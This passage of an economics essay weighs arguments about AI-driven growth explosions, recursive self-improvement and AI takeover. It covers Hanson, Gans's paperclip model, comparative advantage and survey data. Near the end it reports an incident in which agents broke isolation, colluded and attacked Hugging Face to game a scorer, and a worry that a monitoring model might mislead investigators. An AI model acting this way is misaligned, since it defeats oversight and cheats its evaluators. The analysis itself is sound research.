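| 100-fold | 1.98 | 10 |
| Infinite | 2 | no limit |

The doubling in the harmonic case assumes that the programmers do nothing once AI does their work. If they made up half the staff and all start working with customers, the amount of customer work also doubles, and output quadruples. Acemoglu's degree of substitution produces the same fourfold gain when AI does half of all tasks for free.

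Spending patterns help show which formula fits an economy. If the firm divides its money to get the most output, a hundredfold gain in coding cuts coding's share of costs from 50 percent to about 9 percent in the harmonic case, and the rest goes to the slow task. In the geometric case, coding's share stays at 50 percent.

In the 1960s, the economist William Baumol described the first pattern, which economists call Baumol's cost disease. A string quartet takes as many musicians and as many minutes to perform as it did in Mozart's day, but musicians' pay has to keep up with wages in industries that have become more productive. Concerts therefore become more expensive compared with manufactured goods.

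On balance, American data fit Baumol's pattern. Nordhaus examined 89 categories of consumer spending between 1929 and 2012 and found that those whose prices fell fastest tended to lose a little of their share. The effect on total growth was only about a tenth of a percentage point a year. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* cites research by Acemoglu, David Autor and Christina Patterson confirming that uneven innovation across industries has slowed American productivity growth. Jones adds that people have 100 million times more transistors on their desktop computers than in the 1970s, but are not nearly that much more productive.

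Information technology fits the pattern less well. Nordhaus found that its share of consumer spending had risen as its prices fell, though he saw no consistent pattern across its six categories. People also find ways around bottlenecks. Mail delivery stayed slow, for example, but email let people send most messages without it.

The harmonic mean therefore reasonably describes AI as long as some essential tasks still need people. If AI and robots could do every task, the remaining limits would be things like energy, materials and the time experiments take. Coey (2025) argues that cost disease is mostly a distraction, because AI could transform large parts of the economy even if total growth stayed slow. He thinks the important question is how much AI raises productivity in each sector.

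*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2018) uses Baumol's idea to explain how growth can stay steady while machines take over more work. In one version of its model, machines take over a fixed fraction of the remaining human tasks each year. This raises growth, but automated tasks become cheap and shrink as a share of the economy, which lowers it. The two effects can balance for a very long time, and growth then depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

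The model in Aghion and colleagues (2019) doesn't rule out an explosion, because they also consider AI that produces new ideas. Their slides on the paper list workers whom machines might replace, ending with "maybe researchers, maybe everyone?"

### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

Nordhaus asked what economic statistics would look like if a growth explosion were coming. He defined a singularity as growth above 20 percent a year and argued that it requires computers and software to substitute easily for labor. In one simulation, the number of workers stays constant, capital becomes 10 percent more productive each year, and the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily capital replaces labor, is 1.25. Growth "goes off the charts" after about 70 years. Wages also soar, but workers' share of income shrinks towards zero.

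His 2017 draft compared six predictions with American data, most of which ended between 2012 and 2015:

| If a singularity is approaching | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|
| Capital substitutes easily for labor | Ambiguous: the elasticity is close to 1 |
| Productivity growth speeds up | No: it peaked in the 1950s |
| Capital's share of income rises | Yes, but it would not reach 80 percent until about 2100 |
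| The capital stock grows ever faster relative to output | No: the ratio has fallen slowly since 1960 |
| Information technology makes up more of the capital stock | Yes, but it is more than a century from dominance |
| Productivity surges outside the technology industry, revealing gains that official figures miss | No |

The published version, Nordhaus (2021), reached the same conclusion. A reader in the forum discussion *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?* counted seven tests in it, of which five failed and two pointed to a singularity at least a century away. Another reader replied that even a singularity that distant would be one of the most important facts about the future. Hanson was harsher about the theory, writing in *Failed Singularity Model* that the best estimates for four of the six predictions had the wrong sign.

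The dates are the weakest part of Nordhaus's results. He obtained them by extending recent trends at a constant pace, but a singularity is by definition a departure from such trends, and he called the exercise primitive. The negative results are more useful because they show that information technology had not begun to cause an economic explosion by the middle of the 2010s, despite an enormous fall in the price of computing. However, they predate AI that reasons and writes software, so they can't show how an economy would respond to it.

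### Could one project outgrow the world?

National statistics would also not show a break that began inside one company. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated that possibility on a blog in late 2008 and later published the exchange as a book. Yudkowsky thought an AI system able to improve its own design might become far more capable within weeks or even hours, because each improvement would make it better at finding the next. He thought the whole process could happen in one place.

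Hanson expected the gains to be spread widely. Scott Alexander recalls in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that Hanson compared AI to the agricultural and industrial revolutions, in which each invention helped many people develop others. Better gears helped engineers build steam engines, and steam engines made railroads possible. Hanson argued that most progress comes from many small improvements and that any one project gets most of them from outside. Its own discoveries also spread to others as employees change jobs and competitors copy its products. Britain, for example, industrialized first, but other countries copied its machines within decades.

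Hanson thought that change could be fast. In his 2008 article *Economics of the Singularity*, he suggested that the world economy, which then doubled about every 15 years, might come to double in months or even weeks. He disagreed with Yudkowsky mainly about whether one project could leave everyone else behind.

How long an AI project would take to catch up with its rivals depends on how much faster it grows. Suppose it has a thousandth of the research capacity of everyone else combined, so it needs ten more doublings than they do to catch up. If it doubles every three months and they double every four, it gains one doubling a year and needs ten years. If it doubles every week instead, it needs about two and a half months. Leaks from the project make the first case more likely, because they speed up the rivals as well.

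The evidence since 2008 favors Hanson on this question. Several companies build AI of similar ability, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model in January 2025, four months after OpenAI previewed its first. Today's models also learn from text written by millions of people, which fits his view that a project gets most of its knowledge from outside. Yudkowsky was more accurate about generality, since one training method has produced systems that write code, prove theorems and translate. He has since written that AI advanced faster and earlier than he had argued in his debate with Hanson.

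A small lead could still become dangerous if progress speeds up. A three-month lead would matter much more if three months brought as much progress as several years do now. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, warn that small differences in skill between AI companies could then turn into large differences in power.

### When AI does AI research

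The third reason to expect gradual change is that research usually becomes less productive over time, while Yudkowsky's scenario requires it to stay productive. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020) estimated that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Companies sustained the improvement only by hiring more researchers.

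Recursive self-improvement works in the opposite direction, because better AI adds to the research effort. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes the prospect of an intelligence explosion as a contest between these two forces. Suppose AI does all the research on its own software, and doubling the software's efficiency also doubles the research effort. Progress then accelerates only if a doubling of effort yields more than one further doubling of efficiency:

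| Doublings of efficiency per doubling of effort | First doubling takes | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 12 months | 24 | 48 | 96 |
| One | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Two | 12 months | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 |

The table assumes that, at any given stage, twice the effort means twice the speed. In the last row, an infinite number of doublings would fit into about 41 months. Long before that, researchers would run short of something else, such as chips or electricity.

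In reality AI does only part of the research. Cunningham and eight other economists, including Halperin, estimated whether it already contributes enough for what they call self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress speeds up without any extra people or chips. They measured AI's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Their reasoning has three steps:

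1. Algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power needed to reach a given ability, has roughly tripled each year. Research inputs have also roughly tripled, so one doubling of effort yields about one doubling of efficiency.
2. A doubling of efficiency raises the index by about 4.5 points.
3. Progress therefore sustains itself if 4.5 points are enough to double research effort, which takes an increase of about 15 percent per point.

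To see how close AI is to that threshold, they compared two of Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers said in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. If the earlier model hadn't helped at all, productivity rose by about 9 percent per point. At that rate, doubling efficiency would raise research effort by just under half, so the loop would not sustain itself.

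Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold gain is probably an overestimate. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would imply only 2 to 4 percent per point.

Other numbers in the paper weaken its reassuring result. In one estimate it cites, algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research inputs still tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7 percent, below the 9 percent gain. The 9 percent is also an average over 16 points. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, the gain over those last four was about 19 percent per point, well above the threshold. Nobody has shown that this happened, but the paper reports that the effect has been growing.

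In a METR research note (2026), two of the economists called the calculation "very loose" and said they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The paper supports the claim that AI research had probably not begun to sustain its own acceleration, but it gives much less support to a prediction that this won't happen by 2028.

### What the laboratories measure

AI companies report a rapid change in how they work. *RSI Is the New AGI* cites Anthropic's claim that Claude writes 80 percent of the company's code, up from less than 5 percent before early 2025. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic's engineers each merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In Anthropic's comparison of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 percent for models released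 in 2025.

OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) described an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's use of coding agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 a day in late August.

None of these figures measures how much faster research is going. A program that takes 800 lines may be no better than one that takes 100, and spending on agents is a cost of research, not a result. The companies chose what to publish, and the survey answers come from employees. In the METR trial, programmers believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down, which is a reason to distrust such answers. The figures on research decisions are the most relevant, but making good decisions is only one part of research.

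Bottlenecks can also occur inside AI research. If training a model requires two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI improves only one, total efficiency can at most double, however efficient that process becomes. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce "growth spurts" that fade. They also cite an estimate that about 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and only 10 percent to final training runs. Experiments may therefore be another limit, because if AI has more ideas but no more chips to test them on, many of the ideas will have to wait.

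The start of a self-sustaining acceleration might be hard to notice. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the strength of the self-improvement loop with the speed at which research gets harder, using a number like the reproduction number of an epidemic. When the number is above 1, each improvement leads to larger ones. The number can pass 1 before anyone sees progress speed up, and progress can be fast while it is below 1, for example because companies are buying more chips. An epidemic with 100 cases and a reproduction number of 1.1 will produce 110 new cases in the next round, which is hard to tell apart from the 90 it would produce at 0.9.

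### Does gradual growth mean low risk?

People could lose control of AI before economic growth changes much. Cunningham and colleagues think AI is more likely to accelerate first in fields where computers can check the results, such as software and mathematics, than across the whole economy. An AI system might become very good at hacking and at improving other AI systems while hospitals, builders and schools worked much as before, so GDP would show little sign of the danger.

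People could also lose control slowly. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe how people might hand over one decision after another until they have little influence. For example, a bank might let AI approve small loans, then large ones, and then let it supervise other AI systems. Each step would save money, and after twenty years perhaps nobody at the bank could do the work or judge whether the AI was doing it well. If governments and armies did the same, humanity could lose control permanently while the economy grew by 3 percent a year.

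A slow transition also exposes people to the danger for longer. A 1 percent yearly chance of catastrophe adds up to about 5 percent over five years, but a 0.2 percent yearly chance adds up to almost 10 percent over fifty. A slower transition is safer only if it reduces the yearly risk enough to make up for the extra years.

The skeptics' best point about gradual change is that there is good reason to think it would make AI safer, since people usually make technology safer by studying its failures. Suppose it takes a year to find and fix a dangerous fault in an AI system. If companies release a more capable generation every year, one will appear before the fix is ready, but if they release one every two months, six will. Cunningham and colleagues agree that a sudden acceleration would leave less time for technical and social safeguards. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also warns that AI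 able to build its own successors might raise the risk that people lose control.

Extra time helps only if people notice the failures and act on them. Nordhaus expected the economic effects of a singularity to "flash warning signals" long in advance, but he also wrote that a single unethical designer could release a superintelligent system without safeguards. Climate change, the subject he is best known for, has been gradual, and scientists have measured it carefully for decades, but global emissions kept rising for most of that time.

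The hacking incidents of 2026 were a clearer warning than any productivity figure could have been. The agents did damage, but people could still stop them and study what had gone wrong. Slower development would give companies more time to correct such faults before building systems that are harder to stop.

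## Competition, trade and law as restraints on powerful AI

Some economists think that even AI systems too powerful for people to control would have reasons to leave people alone. Other AI systems might resist them, people might have something they want to buy, and they might gain more from peace than from conquest. Robin Hanson has made similar arguments for many years. According to Shapira, who debated him in July 2024, Hanson put the chance of doom below 1 percent.

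### When peace pays better than conquest

Economists usually consider how others will respond to one party's actions. A supermarket that doubles its prices won't double its income, because its customers will go elsewhere. Similarly, an AI system that planned to seize the world's resources would have to account for governments, companies and other AI systems that might resist or strike first.

The resulting equilibrium isn't always peaceful. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that people and advanced AIs will by default face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by attacking whatever the other does, although both would prefer peace. Suppose these are the gains from one year:

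| | The AI trades | The AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **People trade** | 3 each | People 0, AI 5 |
| **People attack** | People 5, AI 0 | 1 each |

If people trade, the AI gets 5 by attacking and 3 by trading. If people attack, it gets 1 by attacking too and nothing by trading. Attacking is better for it either way, and the same is true for people, so both sides end up with 1 when they could have had 3 by trading.

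Repeated dealings can make trading a better choice than attacking. An AI that attacks gets 5 in the first year and 1 in each later year, because people no longer trust it, while an AI that trades gets 3 every year. Trading then yields more on average if the relationship has more than a 50 percent chance of continuing each year.

But people can punish an attack only if they survive it. If the AI could wipe them out and go on collecting 5 a year, repetition would make attacking more attractive. That is the situation in the forum post's market model, where one trader can kill all the others. The case for peace therefore depends on what the AI would gain from conquest and whether anyone would be left to resist.

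Salib and Goldstein would give AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. An AI would then have something to lose, and humans and AIs could build trust through many small deals. They think a right not to suffer needless harm would, alone, do little for human safety. In a 2025 interview on the podcast *AXRP* (episode 44), Salib said the present system, which treats AIs as the property of their makers or owners, probably increases the risk of catastrophe.

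A drawback of the proposal is that an AI with property can buy chips, robots and political influence. Those purchases would make peace more valuable to it but also make a later attack more likely to succeed. Salib and Goldstein accept that basic rights are not a complete solution, and they also consider imposing legal duties on AIs.

### Hanson on competition and law

Hanson argued against a moratorium on AI in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, April 2023). He thinks the most likely future "looks like lawful capitalism", with many organizations supplying many AIs. In that future, customers abandon systems that misbehave, courts punish companies that break the law, and the best AI in each field has competitors of similar ability. Hanson writes that the organizations that make and use AIs roughly determine the values their systems act on. They also bear most of the losses from mistakes,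 so they have good reason to test for them. Cowen quoted the essay's central passage in Marginal Revolution's *Robin Hanson on AI and existential risk* (2023) and praised its "common sense throughout".

This describes ordinary product faults fairly well. A company whose accounting software invents invoices will lose its customers. A fault that kills everyone is different, because the company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion considers releasing a model with a 1 percent chance of killing everybody. The company's expected loss is $10 billion. American agencies value a life at $10 million, which puts the expected loss to Americans alone at about $34 trillion, more than 3,000 times as much.

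Gans (2025), in *Can Socially Minded Governance Control the Artificial General Intelligence Beast?*, modeled competition between developers, assuming that AGI is risky but that safe versions are possible. He found that a developer whose funders cared about safety more than profit could not minimize the harm from unrestricted products released by for-profit rivals.

Prakash Narayanan, a former investment banker, gave Shapira a cruder version of the argument from competition. He described AI as a multiplayer game in which somebody has to pay for every data center, and put the chance of doom at zero, or 5 percent at most. But having to pay wouldn't restrain an AI that could take what it needed.

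Hanson's older argument is that sharing a law with future robots matters more than sharing values with them. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he asked readers to imagine that they had to leave their country and choose another. He wrote that they would want useful neighbors who obeyed the law, and wouldn't look for a place where the people were weak and stupid or study surveys of the inhabitants' values. He thinks people should choose future robots in the same way.

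Hanson compares humanity in a world of vastly more capable robots to a retiree choosing a country to live in. The retiree has little work to offer and lives on savings, so he needs neighbors who respect his property. Hanson argues that if robots use the same law as people to settle disputes among themselves, people could live comfortably on their "retirement income" in a strange but very rich world.

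AIs might spare people's property because seizing it could risk more than they would gain. If people owned 5 percent of the world's wealth and AIs owned the rest, seizing the human share would make the AIs only about 5 percent richer. If the seizure had more than a 5 percent chance of destroying the whole system of property, and with it everything the AIs owned, they could expect to lose by it. On this reasoning, people's property is safer when it is a smaller share of the total.

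The calculation assumes that AIs can't rob people without endangering their own property, but they may be able to if their law clearly distinguishes AIs from everyone else. Human retirees also have protections that people living among AIs might lack. Retirees vote and have children, and the workers who support them expect to grow old themselves, while AIs don't expect to become human.

Hanson also points out that competition already keeps large organizations tolerable, even though they are in effect "super-intelligences" compared with a single person. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* replies that AIs will be much more intelligent than any organization. Organizations also consist of people, so a company that planned to kill everyone would need thousands of employees to go along with it, and any of them could refuse or call the police.

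One of Hanson's readers raised the possibility of a single power that no rival can check. A shared law would then last only as long as that power wanted it to. Such a power could arise from a sudden takeoff or from a gradual series of mergers or alliances.

Others think Hanson gives up too easily on shared values. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* argues that an AI that wanted people to be happy would do far more for them than one that only traded with them. Hanson could accept this and still say that law is easier to achieve. But if nobody can make an AI care about people, it may be equally hard to make it care about the law when it could gain by breaking it.

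### Gans's paperclip AI

Gans examined the best-known story of an AI catastrophe, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's story of a superintelligent AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. The AI takes over more and more resources, resists anyone who tries to stop it, and eventually turns everything into paperclips. Gans introduced his reply in Digitopoly's *Can a superintelligence self-regulate and not destroy us?* (2017), where he called it preliminary. The journal *AI & Society* published the paper in 2026.

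Gans (2018) explains in *AI and the paperclip problem* that the usual economic models assume everyone gains by taking part in a market. A superintelligence might instead take what it wanted, so he used a "jungle" model by Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein, in which stronger agents can seize everything that weaker ones own.

*Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans 2017) models an AI that starts with no power and has to spend resources to acquire it. Suppose people own 100 units in total, spread evenly from the weakest person to the strongest, and the cost of power rises with the square of the share of people the AI can overpower. If overpowering everyone costs 30 units, each further step brings in more than it costs, so the AI takes all 100 units and has 70 left for paperclips. If overpowering everyone costs 100 units, the AI does best to stop at half the people, having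 taken 50 units and spent 25.

So far this supports Bostrom. Gans then assumes that an AI can improve only by switching on other, specialized AIs, and that to gain power it needs one that specializes in power. That specialist would be stronger than the paperclip AI and would want power for its own sake. It would take all the paperclip AI's resources and keep them, so the paperclip AI would end up with no paperclips.

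The paperclip AI therefore faces the same control problem with the specialist that people face with AI, so it chooses not to build one. It can still build AIs that research better ways to make paperclips, because they have no power to take its resources. It remains too weak to seize anything and must get what it needs through trade.

Gans's argument depends on how likely the AI is to keep control of a power-seeking helper, and he sets that chance at zero. Suppose the AI has 10 units of steel and could have 110 if the helper obeyed it. If it wants as many paperclips as possible on average, it should build the helper whenever the chance of obedience exceeds 9 percent. If people own a million times as much as the AI does, a chance of one in a million is enough.

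The behavior of AI companies also suggests that an AI might take such a gamble. Their leaders say they can't be sure of controlling the systems they are trying to build, but they keep building them because success would be so valuable.

Gans discusses two objections to his own argument. The first is that a superintelligence might be better than people at specifying what its helper should do, such as handing over the resources and then stopping. He replies that the helper could never be certain its work was finished, so it would keep accumulating power just in case. The second is that an AI might improve itself and keep its original goal, without creating a separate AI. Gans says his paper can't settle whether that is possible, and that if it is, the danger returns.

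An AI might also run more copies of itself. Copies with the same goal would have no reason to rob one another, so Gans's control problem wouldn't arise. Making copies may require only more chips, and a thousand working together could be far more powerful than one.

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2024) likewise questions the assumption that capable AIs would naturally try to improve themselves, and argues that their incentives are more complicated. But this kind of reasoning does not rule out that a person could succeed in deliberately building an AI that seeks power, which Gans calls the greater risk.

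He also claims that a paperclip AI that only trades can't make people worse off. That is too strong, because people can lose from trades between others. If an AI translates books almost for free, publishers and readers gain, but a translator may lose her livelihood even though nobody has taken anything from her.

### What people could still sell

Economists' standard answer to the fear that a more capable competitor will leave someone with nothing to sell comes from David Ricardo. He explained in 1817 that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, as long as they differ in what they must give up to produce each good.

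Suppose an AI and a person can each spend an hour on research or on caring for the sick:

| | Research per hour | Care per hour | Research given up for one unit of care |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 100 | 50 | 2 |
| Person | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The AI is 100 times better than the person at research and 50 times better at care. But the AI gives up 2 units of research to provide a unit of care, while the person gives up only 1, so the person has a comparative advantage in care. If the person provides one unit of care in exchange for 1.5 units of research, each gains half a unit of research, because the AI gives up 1.5 units instead of 2 and the person gets 1.5 instead of 1.

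This shows that people will have something to trade, but not that they can live on what they earn. Suppose the land and energy that keep a person alive for that hour could yield 5 units of research if the AI used them. The AI will never pay more than 2 units for the care the person provides, because it can provide that care itself at that cost. Even without hostility towards people, it would gain at least 3 units an hour by taking that land and energy for its own computers.

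A person without property could starve even if every AI obeyed the law, because staying alive would cost 5 units an hour and work would earn at most 2. Someone who owned three times the land and energy needed to stay alive could rent out the surplus for 10 units an hour and never have to work. In this example, people's survival depends on what they own rather than on comparative advantage.

The result depends on how efficiently AI uses resources. In the example, the AI uses 20 times as much land and energy per hour as a person, so the resources that support a person for an hour would let the AI produce 5 units of research (100 divided by 20). If the AI used more than 50 times as much, those resources would yield less than 2 units, and people could support themselves by working. Better chips would lower the multiple, so people who can support themselves in one decade might not be able to in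 the next.

Something similar happened to horses when tractors and trucks arrived. Horses still had a comparative advantage in some jobs, but feeding and stabling them often cost more than their work was worth. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million by 1960. Unlike people, horses owned no property and had no say in what happened to them.

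### When trade protected the weaker side

History has no example of people trading with a more intelligent species. The Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho, writing about AI and political power, considers colonialism's cultural devastation of indigenous societies the closest precedent. But relations between colonial powers and weaker peoples varied, and the differences are informative.

Trade protected Cree and other Indigenous trappers in what is now Canada while outsiders needed their work more than their land. The Hudson's Bay Company, chartered in England in 1670, depended on the trappers for its furs. It had few employees in the region and rarely fought them. The trappers could also sell to French traders and later to the rival North West Company, until the two companies merged in 1821. In 1869 the Hudson's Bay Company agreed to sell its claim to the region to Canada for £300,000, without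 consulting the people who lived there. The new owners mainly wanted land for settlers, and in the following years officials withheld food from hungry Plains communities to force them onto reserves.

The people of the Banda Islands, in what is now Indonesia, grew practically all the world's nutmeg, but supplying such a valuable product did not protect them. In 1621 the Dutch East India Company killed, enslaved or drove out most of the roughly 15,000 islanders. It could still produce nutmeg without them, because it brought in enslaved people to work the plantations.

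Siam, now Thailand, did better. It opened its markets to Britain in 1855 and remained independent while Britain and France colonized its neighbors. Trade made Siam useful to Britain, but rivalry between the two empires probably mattered more. In 1896 Britain and France agreed to respect the independence of central Siam, because each preferred a buffer state to a border with the other. Siam still had to give up large territories on its edges.

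The Cherokee had trade and also won in court. In 1832 the US Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on their land, but the federal government still forced them west, and thousands died. Throughout this period, American courts protected settlers' property from other settlers. In 1823 the Supreme Court had ruled that private buyers couldn't acquire valid title to land directly from Native Americans, which helped make settlers' titles more secure. This history gives little support to Hanson's hope that AIs would endanger their own property by taking people's.

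In all these cases both sides were human. The Siamese could buy rifles and hire European advisers, and the Cherokee had supporters among American voters. People facing a superintelligence might not be able to catch up or find allies. But unlike the Cherokee, they would write the laws and own nearly everything at the start.

### Smith's case for coexistence

In December 2025, Smith (2025) explained in *My thoughts on AI safety* why he was not very afraid that superintelligence would destroy humanity. He compared anyone who tries to predict its behavior to ants five million years ago wondering what humans would do to their anthills. He granted that it might kill everyone, and said he knew of no law of the universe that ruled this out. But he pointed out that people can argue that many technologies might cause unforeseen catastrophes, and he thought an intelligent species would probably do badly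 if it stopped inventing things out of such fear.

Smith had become more worried about other kinds of AI catastrophe by the time he wrote Noahpinion's *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, but the post restates his main reason for expecting humans and AI to coexist. He thinks an AI able to control the physical world would already be wise enough to see that peaceful cooperation is a better long-term bet than genocide. He notes that smarter people and richer societies tend to be more peaceful, and he more or less expects the same of smarter AI.

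He adds that AI can't yet do without people. To reproduce by itself, it would have to control mines, chip factories, data centers and the manufacture of robots. Robots are still too crude for that, so AI will need people to act for it in the physical world for years. This is a good reason to doubt that an AI would attack soon, since it would be destroying its own power supply. But this dependence protects people less each time a company automates another step.

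Some evidence supports Smith's point about wealth and peace. Murder rates in western Europe have fallen more than tenfold since the Middle Ages. But the people who became more peaceful were dealing with others who could trade, vote and fight back. Animals can do none of these things, and intelligence and wealth have not stopped people from harming them when they gain by it. Rich countries have created nature reserves and banned some kinds of cruelty, yet people worldwide slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, and they tend to eat more meat as they grow richer.

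Whether an AI would gain more by cooperating also depends on what it wants. In the example of research and care, an AI that cared only about research would gain more by using people's resources than by trading with them, and greater intelligence would only help it see this sooner. Smith's argument works for an AI that values people, enjoys a varied world or fears retaliation, but he would have to show that developers are likely to build one.

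Smith compares the future he hopes for to a much kinder version of how the United States treats Native Americans today. But that treatment came only after the European conquest of the Americas, which he also uses as his picture of an AI takeover. The Native American population of the United States had fallen to about a quarter of a million by 1900, and tribal land now makes up only about 2 percent of the country. The comparison is comforting only if people could receive the later treatment without first being conquered.

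### Conditions for safety, and the evidence on collusion

The four arguments depend on different conditions:

| Argument | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Hanson's lawful competition | Many AIs have similar strength; courts can enforce property rights against all of them; AIs don't agree to leave people out; people still own something |
| Gans's paperclip AI | An AI can become powerful only by building a separate AI that it can't control; AIs don't form coalitions; nobody builds a power-seeking AI on purpose |
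| Comparative advantage | AIs pay instead of taking; people earn more than their upkeep costs or hold on to enough property |
| Smith's coexistence | AI becomes wise enough to choose peace before it can do without people; peace serves its goals better than conquest |

Hanson's and Gans's arguments both depend on AIs not combining against people. Gans's jungle model excludes all coalitions, so it also understates people's strength, because they have usually beaten stronger opponents by joining forces.

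In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents at OpenAI found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another and had given them hacking tests, many of them impossible to pass as intended. About 700 of the agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how an automated scorer would judge their work. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

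The agents divided up the work and accepted assignments from one another, and some risked failing their own tests to gather information for the group. An economist might have expected each agent to use the others' discoveries and contribute nothing, since each had its own test to pass. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main part of the attack quickly joined in. Wijk and colleagues report that the agents realized the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group's effort to cheat and because they were generally inclined to help their peers.

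The incident shows that separating AI agents and giving them individual goals doesn't guarantee they will act separately. It is much weaker evidence about how competing AIs would behave, because about 95 percent of the agents in the attack were copies of one OpenAI research model and the rest were copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents also had little reason to compete, since a method of fooling the scorer would have helped all of them. In Hanson's scenario, AIs from different companies compete for the same customers, and one often gains when another fails.

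Training may also explain some of the cooperation. One researcher noted that the agents had learned in training to work together in certain situations, but the investigators did not examine whether this contributed. The agents sometimes got in one another's way and had to deal with impersonation. They were trying to cheat on a test, not to take people's property, so the incident doesn't show that AIs would unite for that purpose.

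It does cast doubt on using copies of a model to supervise one another. The investigators had too many records to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to analyze them. They did not catch it lying, but they could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them.

Hanson's argument depends more on the number of independent AIs than on the number of agents. If three companies each run a million copies of their own model, there may be only three separate parties, which could reach an agreement much more easily than three million. Researchers could test whether rivalry prevents collusion by giving agents from competing companies a shared task, rewarding each for reporting the others' misconduct, and checking whether they report it or help to hide it.

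## Whether training in economics explains the skepticism

Andrew Leigh, an Australian government minister and former economics professor, thinks economists neglect human extinction because of the tools they use. In his Giblin Lecture of May 21, 2026 (Australian Treasury, 2026), he said those tools suit marginal changes, risks that people can price, and outcomes within a familiar range. He said economists are less comfortable with very unlikely events of enormous scale, especially when the probabilities are uncertain.

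This fits much of what the skeptics have argued. Cowen looks for signs of doom in share prices, Hanson expects competition and law to restrain AI, and many growth economists expect change to be slow. But people can easily find a habit of thought behind an opinion after the fact. If training in economics produced the skepticism, economists should see less danger than other experts who expect equally powerful AI, give similar reasons to one another, and change their minds mainly when economic data change.

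### What surveys have measured

The Forecasting Research Institute held a forecasting tournament on existential risks from June to October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT, with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent, and the median AI expert put it at 3 percent. The tournament defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 survivors. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* mentions only the figure of about 3 percent.

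The main results don't separate economists from other participants. But superforecasters come from many occupations, so a career in economics can't be the usual reason their estimate was about eight times lower.

In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 11 people who were skeptical of AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 who were concerned about it. The two groups' forecasts of an existential catastrophe by 2100 differed by roughly 20 percentage points, and neither group moved much towards the other. But the skeptics put the chance of AI severely harming humanity within the next thousand years at 30 percent, and the concerned group put it at 40 percent, so much of the disagreement was about how soon the harm might come. These skeptics expected slow change, as many economists do, but most had been chosen for their forecasting records.

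*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), provides the best evidence on economists. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. They described three levels AI might reach by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost any freelance programming job that takes an experienced person five days. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks.

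| Group | Chance of moderate or rapid progress by 2030 | Yearly GDP growth in the late 2040s | The same, if progress by 2030 is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 61% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 62% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 55% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 59% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Economists and AI experts expect similar progress in AI but disagree about how rapid progress would affect the economy. If each growth rate in the last column lasted 25 years, output would reach 2.4 times its starting level on the economists' forecast and 3.6 times on the AI experts'. This gap is the clearest sign that economists think differently, because both groups were asked to imagine the same machines.

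But superforecasters are closer to economists than to AI experts here, which suggests the habit may be reliance on past records rather than something specific to economics. Karger and colleagues also found that the differences between groups were small compared with the differences within them, so knowing someone's profession doesn't help much in guessing their forecast.

The survey may also provide little evidence about famous economists. The researchers invited 4,866 experts of all kinds to take it, and it took eight hours on average. Only two of the 69 economists in the final sample came from the group of Nobel laureates and other well-known names.

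The growth forecasts also don't show what economists think about extinction. In the rapid scenario, the median economist gave a 10 percent chance that growth in the late 2040s would be below 1 percent a year and a 10 percent chance that it would be above 7 percent. An economist who put the chance of extinction at 5 percent could have given the same range, because it leaves out the worst tenth of outcomes.

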